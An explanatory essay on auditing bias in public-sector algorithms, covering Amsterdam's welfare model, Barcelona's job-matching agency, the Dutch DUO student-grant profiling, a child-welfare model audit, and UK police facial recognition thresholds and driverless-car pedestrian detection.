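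Stopping also meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, said the decision was "a bit like no decision" for that reason. The city's leaders had already agreed, in the City of Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm. They sent this reply to the local audit office the month before Groot Wassink announced his decision.

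The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, proposes that investigators check some cases at random while continuing to follow up suspicious signs. Random checks would show how many errors there are among people whom nobody suspects, and the city could use that figure to estimate a false positive rate for its caseworkers. The checks would also give any future model better training data than records of people whom caseworkers had already picked out.

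## Five years of decisions at a public employment agency

Barcelona's public employment service has a much longer record than Amsterdam's Smart Check, which was tried on real applications for only a few months. Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers with employers, and its staff look for candidates on TalentClue, a private company's recruitment platform. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. Galdón-Clavell, of the auditing organisation Eticas, did the work as part of a European Union research project.

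### From vacancy to shortlist

The audit divides recruitment into seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to one analyst, and the analyst turns the employer's requirements into keywords and filters. TalentClue runs the search and returns the matching profiles in ranked order. The analyst then reads them and draws up a shortlist, and the employer interviews candidates and chooses.

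The software, TalentClue, plays a small part in this, but neither the agency nor the auditor could learn whether it matches exact words or similar meanings, how it weighs them, or whether the company has tested it for bias. Analysts can filter by sex and age, and nobody records which filters they use. An analyst could leave every woman out of a search, and the agency couldn't find out.

### Equal totals, unequal shortlists

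The main measure is the share of a group that reaches a given stage, divided by the same share for the most successful group. Under US employment guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. Spanish and EU law have no such threshold.

Men and women did about equally well over the whole process. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those who got jobs, a difference that is not statistically significant. The hiring ratio, which is the women's hiring rate divided by the men's, was 0.93. The shortlists were less even. The ratios below come from the published rates.

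| Vacancies or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.78 |

Candidates with degrees or higher vocational training were about 40 per cent less likely to reach a shortlist than high school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level jobs. Women made up around 60 per cent of candidates in several of the more educated categories, but 37 per cent of those with a secondary certificate. A preference for less educated candidates would therefore disadvantage women even if nobody considered their sex.

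There is less evidence on smaller groups. Non-binary candidates reached a shortlist 3.51 per cent of the time, against 11.89 per cent for men, but they had only 285 entries, so their rate represents about ten shortlistings. The agency forwarded none of them to employers, but it forwarded only about 0.5 per cent of Spanish candidates, and at that rate 285 entries would produce no referrals more than a fifth of the time. Candidates from outside Spain also reached shortlists much less often than Spanish ones. Galdón-Clavell treats this result as only indicative, because many records lack a country of origin and none includes language skills. The paper also gives the size of the non-EU group as 242, which cannot be the number of entries behind its reported forwarding rate of 0.077 per cent.

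The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate halved from about 18 to 9 per cent. If both groups' rates had halved, the gap would still have been more than 3 points. Moon and Guha (2026) show in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* that when an agency serves people strictly in order of priority, the ratio between two groups' chances can grow without limit as places run out. In Barcelona, the groups' chances became more equal. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87, so an auditor using the 0.80 benchmark would have failed the agency in 2017 and passed it in 2022. Nobody documented a deliberate change that would explain the improvement.

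### Applicants, software, staff or employers

Registration explains little of the disparity between men and women, since women made up a slightly larger share of registered candidates than of the city's labour force. It may explain why the data contain nobody aged 55 or over, a group that makes up 15.6 per cent of the labour force. Their complete absence suggests that somebody cut the records off at that age, although the agency may also have failed to reach older job seekers.

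The next disparity is in the list of matches that the analyst and the software produce. Women's profiles matched vacancies with an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men, and the gap persisted within 15 of 20 sectors. Keywords, filters and TalentClue's ranking all affect this result, and nobody can separate their effects without a log of searches.

Analysts shortlist candidates from the matches by hand, so this is the step in which staff are most directly involved. In real estate and architecture, women's share fell from 27.0 per cent of matches to 14.6 per cent of shortlisted candidates. It fell by smaller amounts in three other male-dominated sectors and rose by 4.9 points in healthcare, where women were already the majority. The other fifteen sectors showed no significant change. These differences do not prove that analysts discriminated, because the data do not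 include qualifications, skills or experience. The men may have better fitted the requirements, which employers set.

Candidates' preferences cannot be ruled out as a cause of the gap in full-time jobs. Galdón-Clavell rules them out because analysts choose the matches, but a profile could state that someone wants part-time work, and one of the paper's charts refers to the role a candidate "applied to". The record is weakest on employers, who do not systematically report whom they interviewed or hired, and the reassuring figure of 49.8 per cent depends on that part of the record.

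The large samples also make the results look more certain than they are, because one person can appear in many pairings and the significance tests treat each pairing as independent. About 24 per cent of records do not give the candidate's sex. The full-time gap is probably too wide for repeated entries alone to explain, but the study cannot measure how much any one cause contributes.

### Why testing the software alone misleads

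Galdón-Clavell argues that this system would have passed an audit of the model's outputs, because the audit would have compared registered candidates with hired ones and found no significant difference. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, relies on similar overall ratios. According to research the paper cites, only 5 per cent of 391 employers covered by the law had posted an audit. The research also found that 96 per cent of the posted audits had ratios above 0.80, but employers with poor results have a reason not to post them.

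Comparing registered with hired candidates tests the whole process, including the choices of staff and employers, but the test is coarse because it pools every job and every stage. To test TalentClue alone, the agency could submit pairs of profiles that differ only in sex and compare their rankings. This test might correctly find no bias in the software, yet miss an analyst who filtered by sex, chose keywords that favoured men or passed over women in the results. It might also find a bias that analysts routinely correct. The agency needs both kinds of test, and it could start by logging searches and the reasons for each shortlist.

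### Finding bias without data on origin

Barcelona's records gave most candidates' sex, but the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, held no data on students' origin because of privacy law. From 2012 to 2023, DUO scored students who received a grant for living away from their parents, to decide whose address to check. The rules used type of education, age and distance from the parents' home, and gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents.

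In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a method called hierarchical bias-aware clustering could find the disadvantaged students without data on anyone's origin.

1. Choose a measure of unequal treatment. The auditors used the share of students whom the algorithm classed as high risk, because DUO had recorded real outcomes for only 3,179 students.
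2. Set aside a fifth of the students for a later test.
3. Put the rest in one cluster and split it in two. The program builds two typical profiles from the most common categories of education, age and distance, and assigns each student to the profile that matches on more of them.
4. Find the cluster in which high-risk and other students are most evenly mixed, and split that one in the same way. Repeat until the clusters reach a minimum size.
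5. Assign the students set aside to their nearest clusters, and test whether each cluster's high-risk share differs from everyone else's by more than chance would allow.

The last step needs new students because a program that searches for uneven clusters will find some by chance. For 2014 the method produced three clusters from 214,599 students. The algorithm had classed 3 per cent of the first cluster as high risk, 19 per cent of the second and 50 per cent of the third. The first cluster was all university students, while the third was mostly vocational students who lived close to their parents. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, then supplied totals on migration background for each combination of the three facts. The auditors used these totals to estimate that 10, 17 and 41 per cent of the students in the three clusters had a non-European background.

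The match is less impressive than it looks because DUO's score depended only on the same three facts, so clusters with different scores were bound to exist. Only the outside data connected them to migration. Clusters can also hide part of a disparity. If the algorithm had flagged students evenly within each cluster, those with a non-European background would have been about 1.5 times as likely as others to be high risk. They were actually rated high risk at about twice the rate of students of Dutch descent, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). Holstege and colleagues themselves present the method as a way to decide where human experts should look.

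The totals from Statistics Netherlands also let the auditors compare the algorithm's effect with that of the staff. In Barcelona, nobody could separate the two. After the algorithm scored students, DUO staff looked at their social media and other details, and chose students with a migration background for home visits 6.2 times as often as other students. Even if that figure includes the algorithm's effect, staff roughly tripled the disparity. Among students the algorithm had rated low risk, staff still chose those with a migration background 1.8 times as often. Personal prejudice may not have been the cause, since instructions such as excluding student residences from home visits could have had the same effect.

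Unequal checks also distorted the record of misuse. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* concludes that DUO found more improper grants among students with a non-European background mainly because it inspected them too often. The government apologised in 2024 and repaid the fines and the grants it had reclaimed. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* reports that the government has since set aside €80 million to compensate students, with up to €2,000 for each.

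### An audit that stayed unpublished

Unlike DUO's auditors, Eticas could not publish what it found when it audited a national child-welfare model in Latin America in 2019 and 2020. It did the audit for the ministry responsible for social policy, at the prompting of the international institution that had paid for the system. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the ministry and the institution never released it. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes the findings without naming the country.

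The model scored 3.9 million children on 280 variables, and each month it suggested alerts for the top 5 per cent. The score predicted whether a child would enter a programme that separates children from their families, an outcome the developers had picked because the model could predict it best. Officials, however, presented the score as a child's risk of harm. Many abused children never enter such a programme, so the model directed staff towards children who resembled past cases.

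The model's advertised accuracy was an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, which is the chance that a randomly chosen child who was later separated had a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not. At the threshold in use, the model flagged only 73 per cent of separated children. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say the rarity of separation, about 3 in 1,000 children, inflated the 0.94. Rarity does not itself change that measure, but it greatly affects the share of flags that are correct. Among 1,000 children, the model would flag 50, including about 2 of the 3 who were later separated, so more than 95 per cent of flags would be false positives for that outcome.

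The model predicted higher risks for indigenous children than for others, although the developers had removed indigenous status from its inputs. Removing it only made the disparity harder to monitor. Predicted risk also rose as parents' education and municipal income fell, and the auditors concluded that the model largely detected poverty. The training and test data did not include children aged 16 and 17, or children without information on their parents, but the model scored them every month.

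A body that commissions an audit of its own system can give the auditor data that no outsider would get. In this case Eticas received broad access, and in return the commissioning bodies controlled whether anyone else saw the results. Eticas does not know whether they adopted any of its recommendations. Of three audits it completed in Latin America, only one was published in full, a 2021 study of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospitals when patients are getting worse. That study was published even though it found that, among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's warnings were right for 68 per cent of the men it flagged but only 39 per cent of the women.

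Three audits are too few to show how often clients suppress bad results, and outsiders cannot check an anonymous account. Eticas also has an interest in its proposal that funders should pay for independent evaluation and write publication into the contract before anyone knows the findings. The proposal is still sound, because if clients can withhold reports, the published ones may make audited systems look better than they are.

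### Why one threshold does not fit every city

Even an auditor who can publish has to decide how large a disparity counts as unfair, and geography complicates the decision. Neighbours tend to have similar outcomes, which statisticians call spatial dependence. A thousand people in a few districts therefore provide less evidence than a thousand people whose outcomes are independent.

Suppose a city has four equal districts and a minority that lives entirely in one of them. A lender refuses 10 per cent of applicants in three districts and 30 per cent in the fourth, where a factory has closed, and the regulator accepts job losses as a legitimate reason. If the closure was equally likely to strike any district, there is a one in four chance that it struck the minority's. An audit would then find refusal rates of 30 per cent for the minority and 10 per cent for everyone else. In the other three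 cases, it would find 10 per cent for the minority and about 17 per cent for everyone else, even though the lender applies the same rule. More applicants would make these rates more precise, but the city would still have only four districts. If the minority lived across forty small districts instead, a gap of 20 points would rarely arise by chance and would be good evidence of discrimination.

*A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in simulated cities of 800 people. Its score compares pairs of people with similar merit, and rises when the one who lives where the protected group is more concentrated gets the worse outcome. Some pairs turn out that way by luck, so even a fair system scores above zero. The researchers set a threshold that only 5 per cent of fair cities exceeded when outcomes did not cluster. The same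 threshold wrongly flagged 21 per cent of fair cities in which outcomes clustered for harmless reasons.

In two of the simulated cities, for example, the borrowed threshold of 0.0441 would have given the wrong result. City A's fair system scored 0.0468 and would have failed, but the average score for a fair system there would be 0.0455, also above the threshold. City B's unfair system scored 0.0405 and would have passed, although a fair system there would score above 0.0396 only 5 per cent of the time.

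The solution is to standardise the procedure instead of the number. The auditor simulates many fair outcomes for the city under review and checks whether the real score stands out from them. This cut false alarms from 21 to 6 per cent when the auditor knew exactly where the protected group lived. When the auditor had to estimate this, which is more realistic, the audit caught only 22 per cent of unfair systems, so a pass is weak evidence of fairness. Someone must also declare in advance how much local variation is legitimate, because this cannot be determined from the data, and anyone who chose the level later could choose it to get the verdict they wanted.

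### What auditors need to see

Audits of this kind need records about people, and the bodies that hold them often refuse. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending in Georgia and one predicting public health coverage in New York. They compared three levels of access:

- totals only, meaning the four outcome counts for each group
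- individual records with the model's predictions
- individual records without the predictions, so that the auditor has to build a copy of the model.

Totals worked well, even after the researchers added random noise to hide any one person's presence. Individual records gave auditors more freedom to look for causes, but only if the data were good. In samples of 1,000 records from the Georgia data, more than 10 per cent identified the wrong racial group as disadvantaged, and in samples of 500 a quarter did. Removing an important variable could hide a large disparity. Some consultants recommend using artificial records that imitate real ones to protect privacy, but these consistently made disparities look smaller than they were.

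*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports simulations in which more data and computing power improved estimates of a fairness gap more than access to the model's internal layers did. Companies resist such access because it could expose trade secrets or personal data, so an auditor might accept more queries instead. The experiment used small models and invented data, and it assumed that companies answered honestly. But internal access was decisive when the task was to detect a company that had swapped in the response to a different input.

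The privacy objection is more serious for data about people. To measure discrimination by ethnicity or sexual orientation, somebody must hold that information. It could leak or be used for another purpose, so European law restricts its collection. People may also not want to share it. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) examines hiring audits that use multi-party computation, a technique for calculating joint statistics without pooling the raw data. Privacy-minded users cared more about how the system would protect and store their data than about the fairness goal or a payment.

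The DUO audit avoided much of this difficulty. DUO sent its records to Statistics Netherlands, which already had data on students' origins. The office returned only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, and left out groups smaller than ten, so neither DUO nor the auditors learned any student's background. But these rules hide small groups. Under them, the office could barely have reported the ten or so shortlistings of non-binary candidates in Barcelona.

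## Police facial recognition in Britain

In Britain a national laboratory measured a disparity directly, whereas the auditors in Barcelona and the Netherlands had to piece disparities together from incomplete records. The police knew the British result for more than a year before the public did. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the face-matching software in the Police National Database suggested the wrong people more often when a photograph showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. They ordered a stricter setting, which greatly reduced the disparity, but dropped it the next month because detectives were getting fewer leads. The pressure to drop it came from officers who wanted a more useful tool, with no visible profit motive.

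### How software compares two faces

A facial recognition system finds the face in a picture and passes it through a neural network, which turns it into a list of numbers, often several hundred of them. Engineers train the network on photographs of many people, with several pictures of each, and adjust it until two pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people do not. The list is useful only as a whole, because no single number represents a feature such as the width of a nose.

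To compare two faces, the software calculates how similar their lists of numbers are. One common method scales each list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1, then multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the products. With lists of only two numbers, faces at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while faces at (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) would score 0.60. The score measures resemblance, not the probability that both pictures show the same person.

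The police set a threshold, and the software reports a match when the similarity score between two faces is above it. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches between strangers who look alike, but it misses more suspects whose picture is blurred, badly lit or years out of date. A network may also be worse at telling people apart in some groups, for instance because its training pictures included few of them. It then scores strangers from those groups as more similar, so they pass the threshold more often.

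### Live scanning and database searches

Live facial recognition cameras scan people as they walk past and compare each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. After an alert, officers nearby decide whether to stop the person, so a false match can lead them to stop a passer-by who is not on the watchlist. In March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. Jacques (2025) writes in *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* that police scanned 13.3 million faces this way between 2015 and September 2025.

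After a crime, an officer can run a retrospective search by submitting a still image, perhaps from a doorbell camera. The software compares it with about 19 million police photographs of people in custody. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), a trained operator then reviews the results and passes any likely match to the investigating officer, who must look for other evidence before acting. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month.

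A false match in a retrospective search poses a risk to people whose custody photographs are in the database, not to the unknown person in the submitted image. Those people may live a long way from the crime, and police have kept some of their photographs unlawfully. Computer Weekly quotes two official estimates of the number kept unlawfully, one of "hundreds of thousands" and the other of several million.

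### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the database software, a 2020 product called Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, for the Home Office. According to its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the test used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men.

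In 3,513 searches, the database held a different picture of the volunteer, which the software should have found. With no threshold, it ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so anybody the software suggested was a false match. The false positive rate here is the share of these searches that returned at least one face above the threshold.

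The table shows the laboratory's rates as expected numbers per 1,000 searches. The first seven rows count searches that return a false match when the person is not in the database. The last row counts searches that find the right person when that person is in the database.

| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0 | 12 | 99 | 385 | 716 |
| Black men | 0 | 0 | 4 | 62 | 268 |
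| Asian women | 0 | 0 | 30 | 209 | 480 |
| Asian men | 0 | 4 | 53 | 158 | 386 |
| White women | 0 | 0 | 1 | 32 | 149 |
| White men | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 84 |
| Everyone | 0 | 2 | 27 | 131 | 326 |
| Right person found, everyone | 919 | 974 | 990 | 995 | 998 |

The widely quoted false match rate of 9.9 per cent for Black women was measured at a threshold of 0.80. The laboratory chose that threshold for its statistical tests because it produced enough false matches to compare groups. At 0.90 no group had any false matches, and at 0.75 the rate for Black women was almost four times as high as at 0.80. Because the rate varies so much with the threshold, the 9.9 per cent figure can mislead when quoted without it.

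Newspapers also reported that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women. The rate was clearly higher for Black women, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The test included 82 white women and, at the average number of searches per volunteer, about 800 searches for them, so their rate of 0.1 per cent represents roughly one false match, and a second would have halved the ratio. The figure for Black women is more reliable because it is based on about 58 false matches, but these came from only 60 women, and the laboratory's standard error of 2.6 points implies a true rate between about 5 and 15 per cent.

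At a stricter threshold, the software misses people in some groups more often than in others. At 0.90, it found 97.9 per cent of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91.3 per cent of the white ones and 86.9 per cent of the Black ones. It missed 17 per cent of the Black men. Raising the threshold therefore removes the disparity in false matches but leaves a smaller one in missed suspects, and those misses harm victims of crime.

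The rates per 1,000 searches do not apply directly to police work, because the national database is about a hundred times larger than the test's and has a different mix of people. Among the arrests that the laboratory cites, about 1 per cent were of Black women and 13 per cent of white women. If the 19 million photographs have the same mix, they include about 190,000 of Black women, six times as many as in the test, and 2.5 million of white women, 84 times as many. If false matches also come only from a person's own group, and each extra photograph adds the same small chance of one, then at a threshold of 0.80 about 49 per cent of searches for Black women who were not in the database would return a false match, compared with 8 per cent for white women. These estimates are rough because many photographs are of the same people, but they suggest that false matches are more frequent in searches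 of the national database than in the test, and that the ratio between groups is smaller.

The mix of people the police search for also affects who is falsely matched. The laboratory estimated who would appear as the top-ranked false match at a threshold of 0.70 if the submitted images had the same demographic mix as arrests. White men would be the largest group, at 29 per cent of false matches, although they account for 69 per cent of arrests. Asian men would make up 27 per cent of false matches but 7 per cent of arrests, and Black women 9 per cent of false matches but 1 per cent of arrests.

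### A stricter setting for one month

The main evidence of how police responded to these findings is a set of National Police Chiefs' Council documents quoted in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold after the warning of September 2024. According to the documents, this greatly reduced bias by race, age and sex but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit, and the council reversed its order the following month.

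Whether that was a reasonable choice depends on how many of the lost results were wrong, which nobody has published. About 420 in every 1,000 searches that used to return someone now returned no one. If most of those results had been wrong, the police lost very little and spared many people from suspicion. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed only about 7 per cent of the correct matches, which suggests that wrong results made up much of the loss. But the test photographs were sharp and most faces in them were turned to the camera. True matches from poor CCTV footage score lower, so a strict threshold would lose more of them in real cases. The police could have settled the question by following up a sample of the lost results.

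The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use, but the Home Office said that "at the operational setting used by police" the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, it did so in 97.4 per cent of searches at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0 per cent at 0.80. The operational setting must therefore have been about 0.80 or lower, where the disparity between groups is large. In the same account, the Home Office said the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances" and did not mention the month-long change of threshold.

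The Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, had learned of the bias only the week before, about 14 months after the police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, by four officials who oversee police forces (Preston, Lowe and colleagues), describes a "concerning in-built bias". The officials knew of no one it had harmed, which they attributed more to luck than to design.

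By then the Home Office had bought a replacement algorithm, and the police had reissued their guidance to operators and updated their assessments under the public sector equality duty. The Home Office defended continued use mainly by saying that trained people check every result.

### How officers treat a match

The laboratory did not test those human checks. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to look at them, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators did not know that a search result is only intelligence and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. Others knew but did not always look for enough corroboration. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took "inappropriate investigative action".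 Users also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, and forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted.

Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. These are the inspectorate's figures, as quoted in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. Under the strict setting of 2024 the share was 14 per cent, so the higher figure is further evidence that forces were not using that setting. The inspectors also found that police did not always log their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why.

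Even careful checks would improve fairness less than the Home Office implies. Suppose operators and investigators catch 95 per cent of false matches for every group. At a threshold of 0.80 in the laboratory's test, false matches per 1,000 searches would fall from 99 to about 5 for Black women, and from 1 to 0.05 for white women. Far fewer people would come under suspicion, but the ratio between the groups would stay the same. It would shrink only if officers were better at spotting errors among Black women than among white women. Psychologists have generally found that people are worse at telling apart faces from other ethnic groups, so in a mostly white police service the ratio could well grow.

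### The police case and its gaps

Police argue that facial recognition helps them identify suspects faster. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study, which found that identifying a suspect takes around 14 days without a database search and typically minutes with one. The factsheet gives the example of Craig Walters, who attacked a woman after following her off a bus. Police searched with CCTV images, including some from the bus, and arrested him within 48 hours. He received a life sentence in 2021.

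The government's case for live scanning relies on a pilot in Croydon, south London, where the Metropolitan Police mounted fixed cameras from October 2025 to March 2026. The cameras led to 173 arrests, and crime in the area was 10.5 per cent lower than a year before, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The Met also reported one false alert among almost half a million faces.

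That false alert figure is plausible, because a watchlist is far smaller than a custody database and the police can use a strict threshold, but it is hard to check. The Met had not released its full evaluation when Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* examined the pilot. The fall in crime is weaker evidence. Without a comparison with similar areas that had no cameras, nobody can say how much of it would have happened anyway, and an arrest count does not show how many people were convicted. A correct match can also burden someone who has done nothing new. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders. They arrested 7 for breaching their conditions and found no breach by the other 79.

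The figures for database searches have a larger gap, because they count possible matches rather than solved crimes. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches in Scotland, about 2 per cent, across the national database and a separate one for child abuse images. Some successes may have gone unrecorded. Still, if the rate is similar in England and Wales, most of the faces that searches return do not identify a suspect, and the drop from 56 to 14 per cent is weak evidence of how many criminals the stricter setting let go.

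### The critics' case and its gaps

Critics object first to the risk of misidentification. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said the inspectors' findings mean innocent people are more likely to face arrest for crimes in towns they have never visited. In London, live cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, who says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity. He took the Met to court. Pete Fussey, a former reviewer of the Met's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

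Groups that oppose live scanning also call it indiscriminate because it checks the faces of everyone who passes. Accuracy tests cannot resolve this objection, which would apply even if the software never made a mistake or treated every demographic group alike.

The fairness of live scanning still depends on the match threshold. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that when the laboratory tested the Met's live system in 2023, false matches rose at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, and a significant imbalance between ethnic groups appeared. These thresholds are not comparable with Cognitec's because they come from a different supplier's software. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police suspended live scanning after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias.

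The critics' numbers have gaps as well. Forces ran more than half a million database searches between 2018 and 2024, and Wilding and Boffey infer that the system could have misidentified thousands of suspects. That is probably true of the software's suggestions, but it does not show how many wrong suggestions passed the human checks. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. This is weak reassurance because some searches go unlogged and nobody counts the people whom police question and then release. Critics also rarely compare the software with what it replaces. Witnesses and officers who recognise a face from CCTV make mistakes too, and no British force has published their error rates by ethnic group.

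### The planned law

The European Union restricts live biometric identification by statute, but Britain has no comprehensive law on police facial recognition. Forces rely on a mix of data protection, human rights and policing rules. On 4 November 2026, a week before the inspectors reported, the government announced that it would legislate. Police would have to use the technology proportionately and on the basis of intelligence, and any tool would need independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. A new oversight body would monitor compliance and could seek a court injunction to stop a force using a system. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that this body would take over and expand the work of existing watchdogs. The government also plans a binding code of practice for the police and a separate one for businesses such as shops.

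William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but thinks it lacks detail. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, which safeguards will be in the statute and which only in the code, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise. As of 17 November, the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain these measures.

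The police already had an independent test for bias and acted on it for a month, so a duty to test would not by itself have changed what happened in 2024. They had no obligation to keep the safer threshold, or to tell a regulator when they abandoned it. To prevent a repeat, the law would have to cover the threshold as well as the software, for example by requiring forces to publish the threshold they use and its error rates for each group.

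The same applies to the replacement algorithm, which police can start using in 2027. The Home Office now calls it "without bias", but when summarising the laboratory's December 2025 test, it said more carefully that the algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". The old software also had a setting at which the laboratory found no false matches in any group, but the police chose not to use that setting.

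## Driverless taxis and the people around them

Pedestrians share the street with driverless taxis even if they never ride in one. Face-matching software makes more mistakes about some groups than others, and a car might likewise fail to detect some people more often, and such an error could be fatal. The best-known evidence of such a disparity concerned skin colour, but that result does not appear in the published version of the study.

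### A finding that changed before publication

In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), from King's College London, Peking University and University College London, tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 photographs taken from cars. These programs draw a box around each person they find in a picture, and the researchers counted a pedestrian as missed if no box overlapped closely enough with the person's true position. The miss rate was 19.67 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and 7.52 points higher for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin. King's publicised this early version of the study that August in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023).

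The published version, *Bias behind the Wheel*, which the researchers presented at a conference in June 2025, reports a slightly wider gap for children and almost no gap for skin tone. The table shows the share of each group that the detectors missed. It includes individual results for Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate detectors, and CSP, which had the widest gap against darker skin.

| Pedestrians | Average of eight detectors | Faster R-CNN | CSP |
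|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 5.2% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 26.1% | 50.4% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 5.9% | 61.4% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 3.3% | 64.8% |
| Men and boys | 20.3% | 3.8% | 33.5% |
| Women and girls | 21.5% | 4.1% | 35.3% |

The change more likely came from a difference in how the researchers ran the detectors or scored the results than from new photographs, because both versions used eight detectors and 3,513 skin-tone labels. This explanation is a guess, since their discussion of the study's limitations does not mention the earlier figure.

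The new average also combines opposing results. All four general-purpose object detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, and the gap was statistically significant for three of them. Three of the four detectors designed for pedestrians missed darker-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points, but the photographs contained only 789 darker-skinned pedestrians, so gaps of that size could be due to chance. The study therefore no longer supports the claim that pedestrian detectors in general detect darker-skinned people less reliably, though a particular detector still might.

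The result for children is much firmer. Every detector missed them significantly more often than adults, and the gap remained when the researchers randomly removed up to four fifths of the adults to make the group sizes more similar. The likely reason is that children take up less of the picture, and detectors are worse at finding small objects. Detection was worse for everyone in the dark. At night the detectors missed 63 per cent of children and 38 per cent of adults, and a gap of 3.4 percentage points appeared between women and men.

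### From photographs to commercial cars

Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, argued in the press release that carmakers usually build on the same open-source systems, and was "quite sure" that their cars have the same biases. Manufacturers do not publish their detection software, so outsiders cannot confirm this, and there are good reasons to expect differences.

Waymo's driverless taxis combine cameras with lidar and radar. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. It works in the dark and records shape rather than colour, so skin tone should affect it less than it affects a camera. Body size still matters because fewer pulses land on a smaller person.

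A car also gets many chances to detect someone. If every video frame were an independent attempt, Faster R-CNN would miss a child in five consecutive frames about once in 830 times, and an adult about once in 2.5 million. Both risks would be far lower than in a single photograph, but the ratio between them would grow from 5 to about 3,000. In practice neither risk falls that far, because whatever hides a child in one frame usually hides the child in the next. Still, the example shows that better detection overall does not necessarily narrow the relative gap between two groups.

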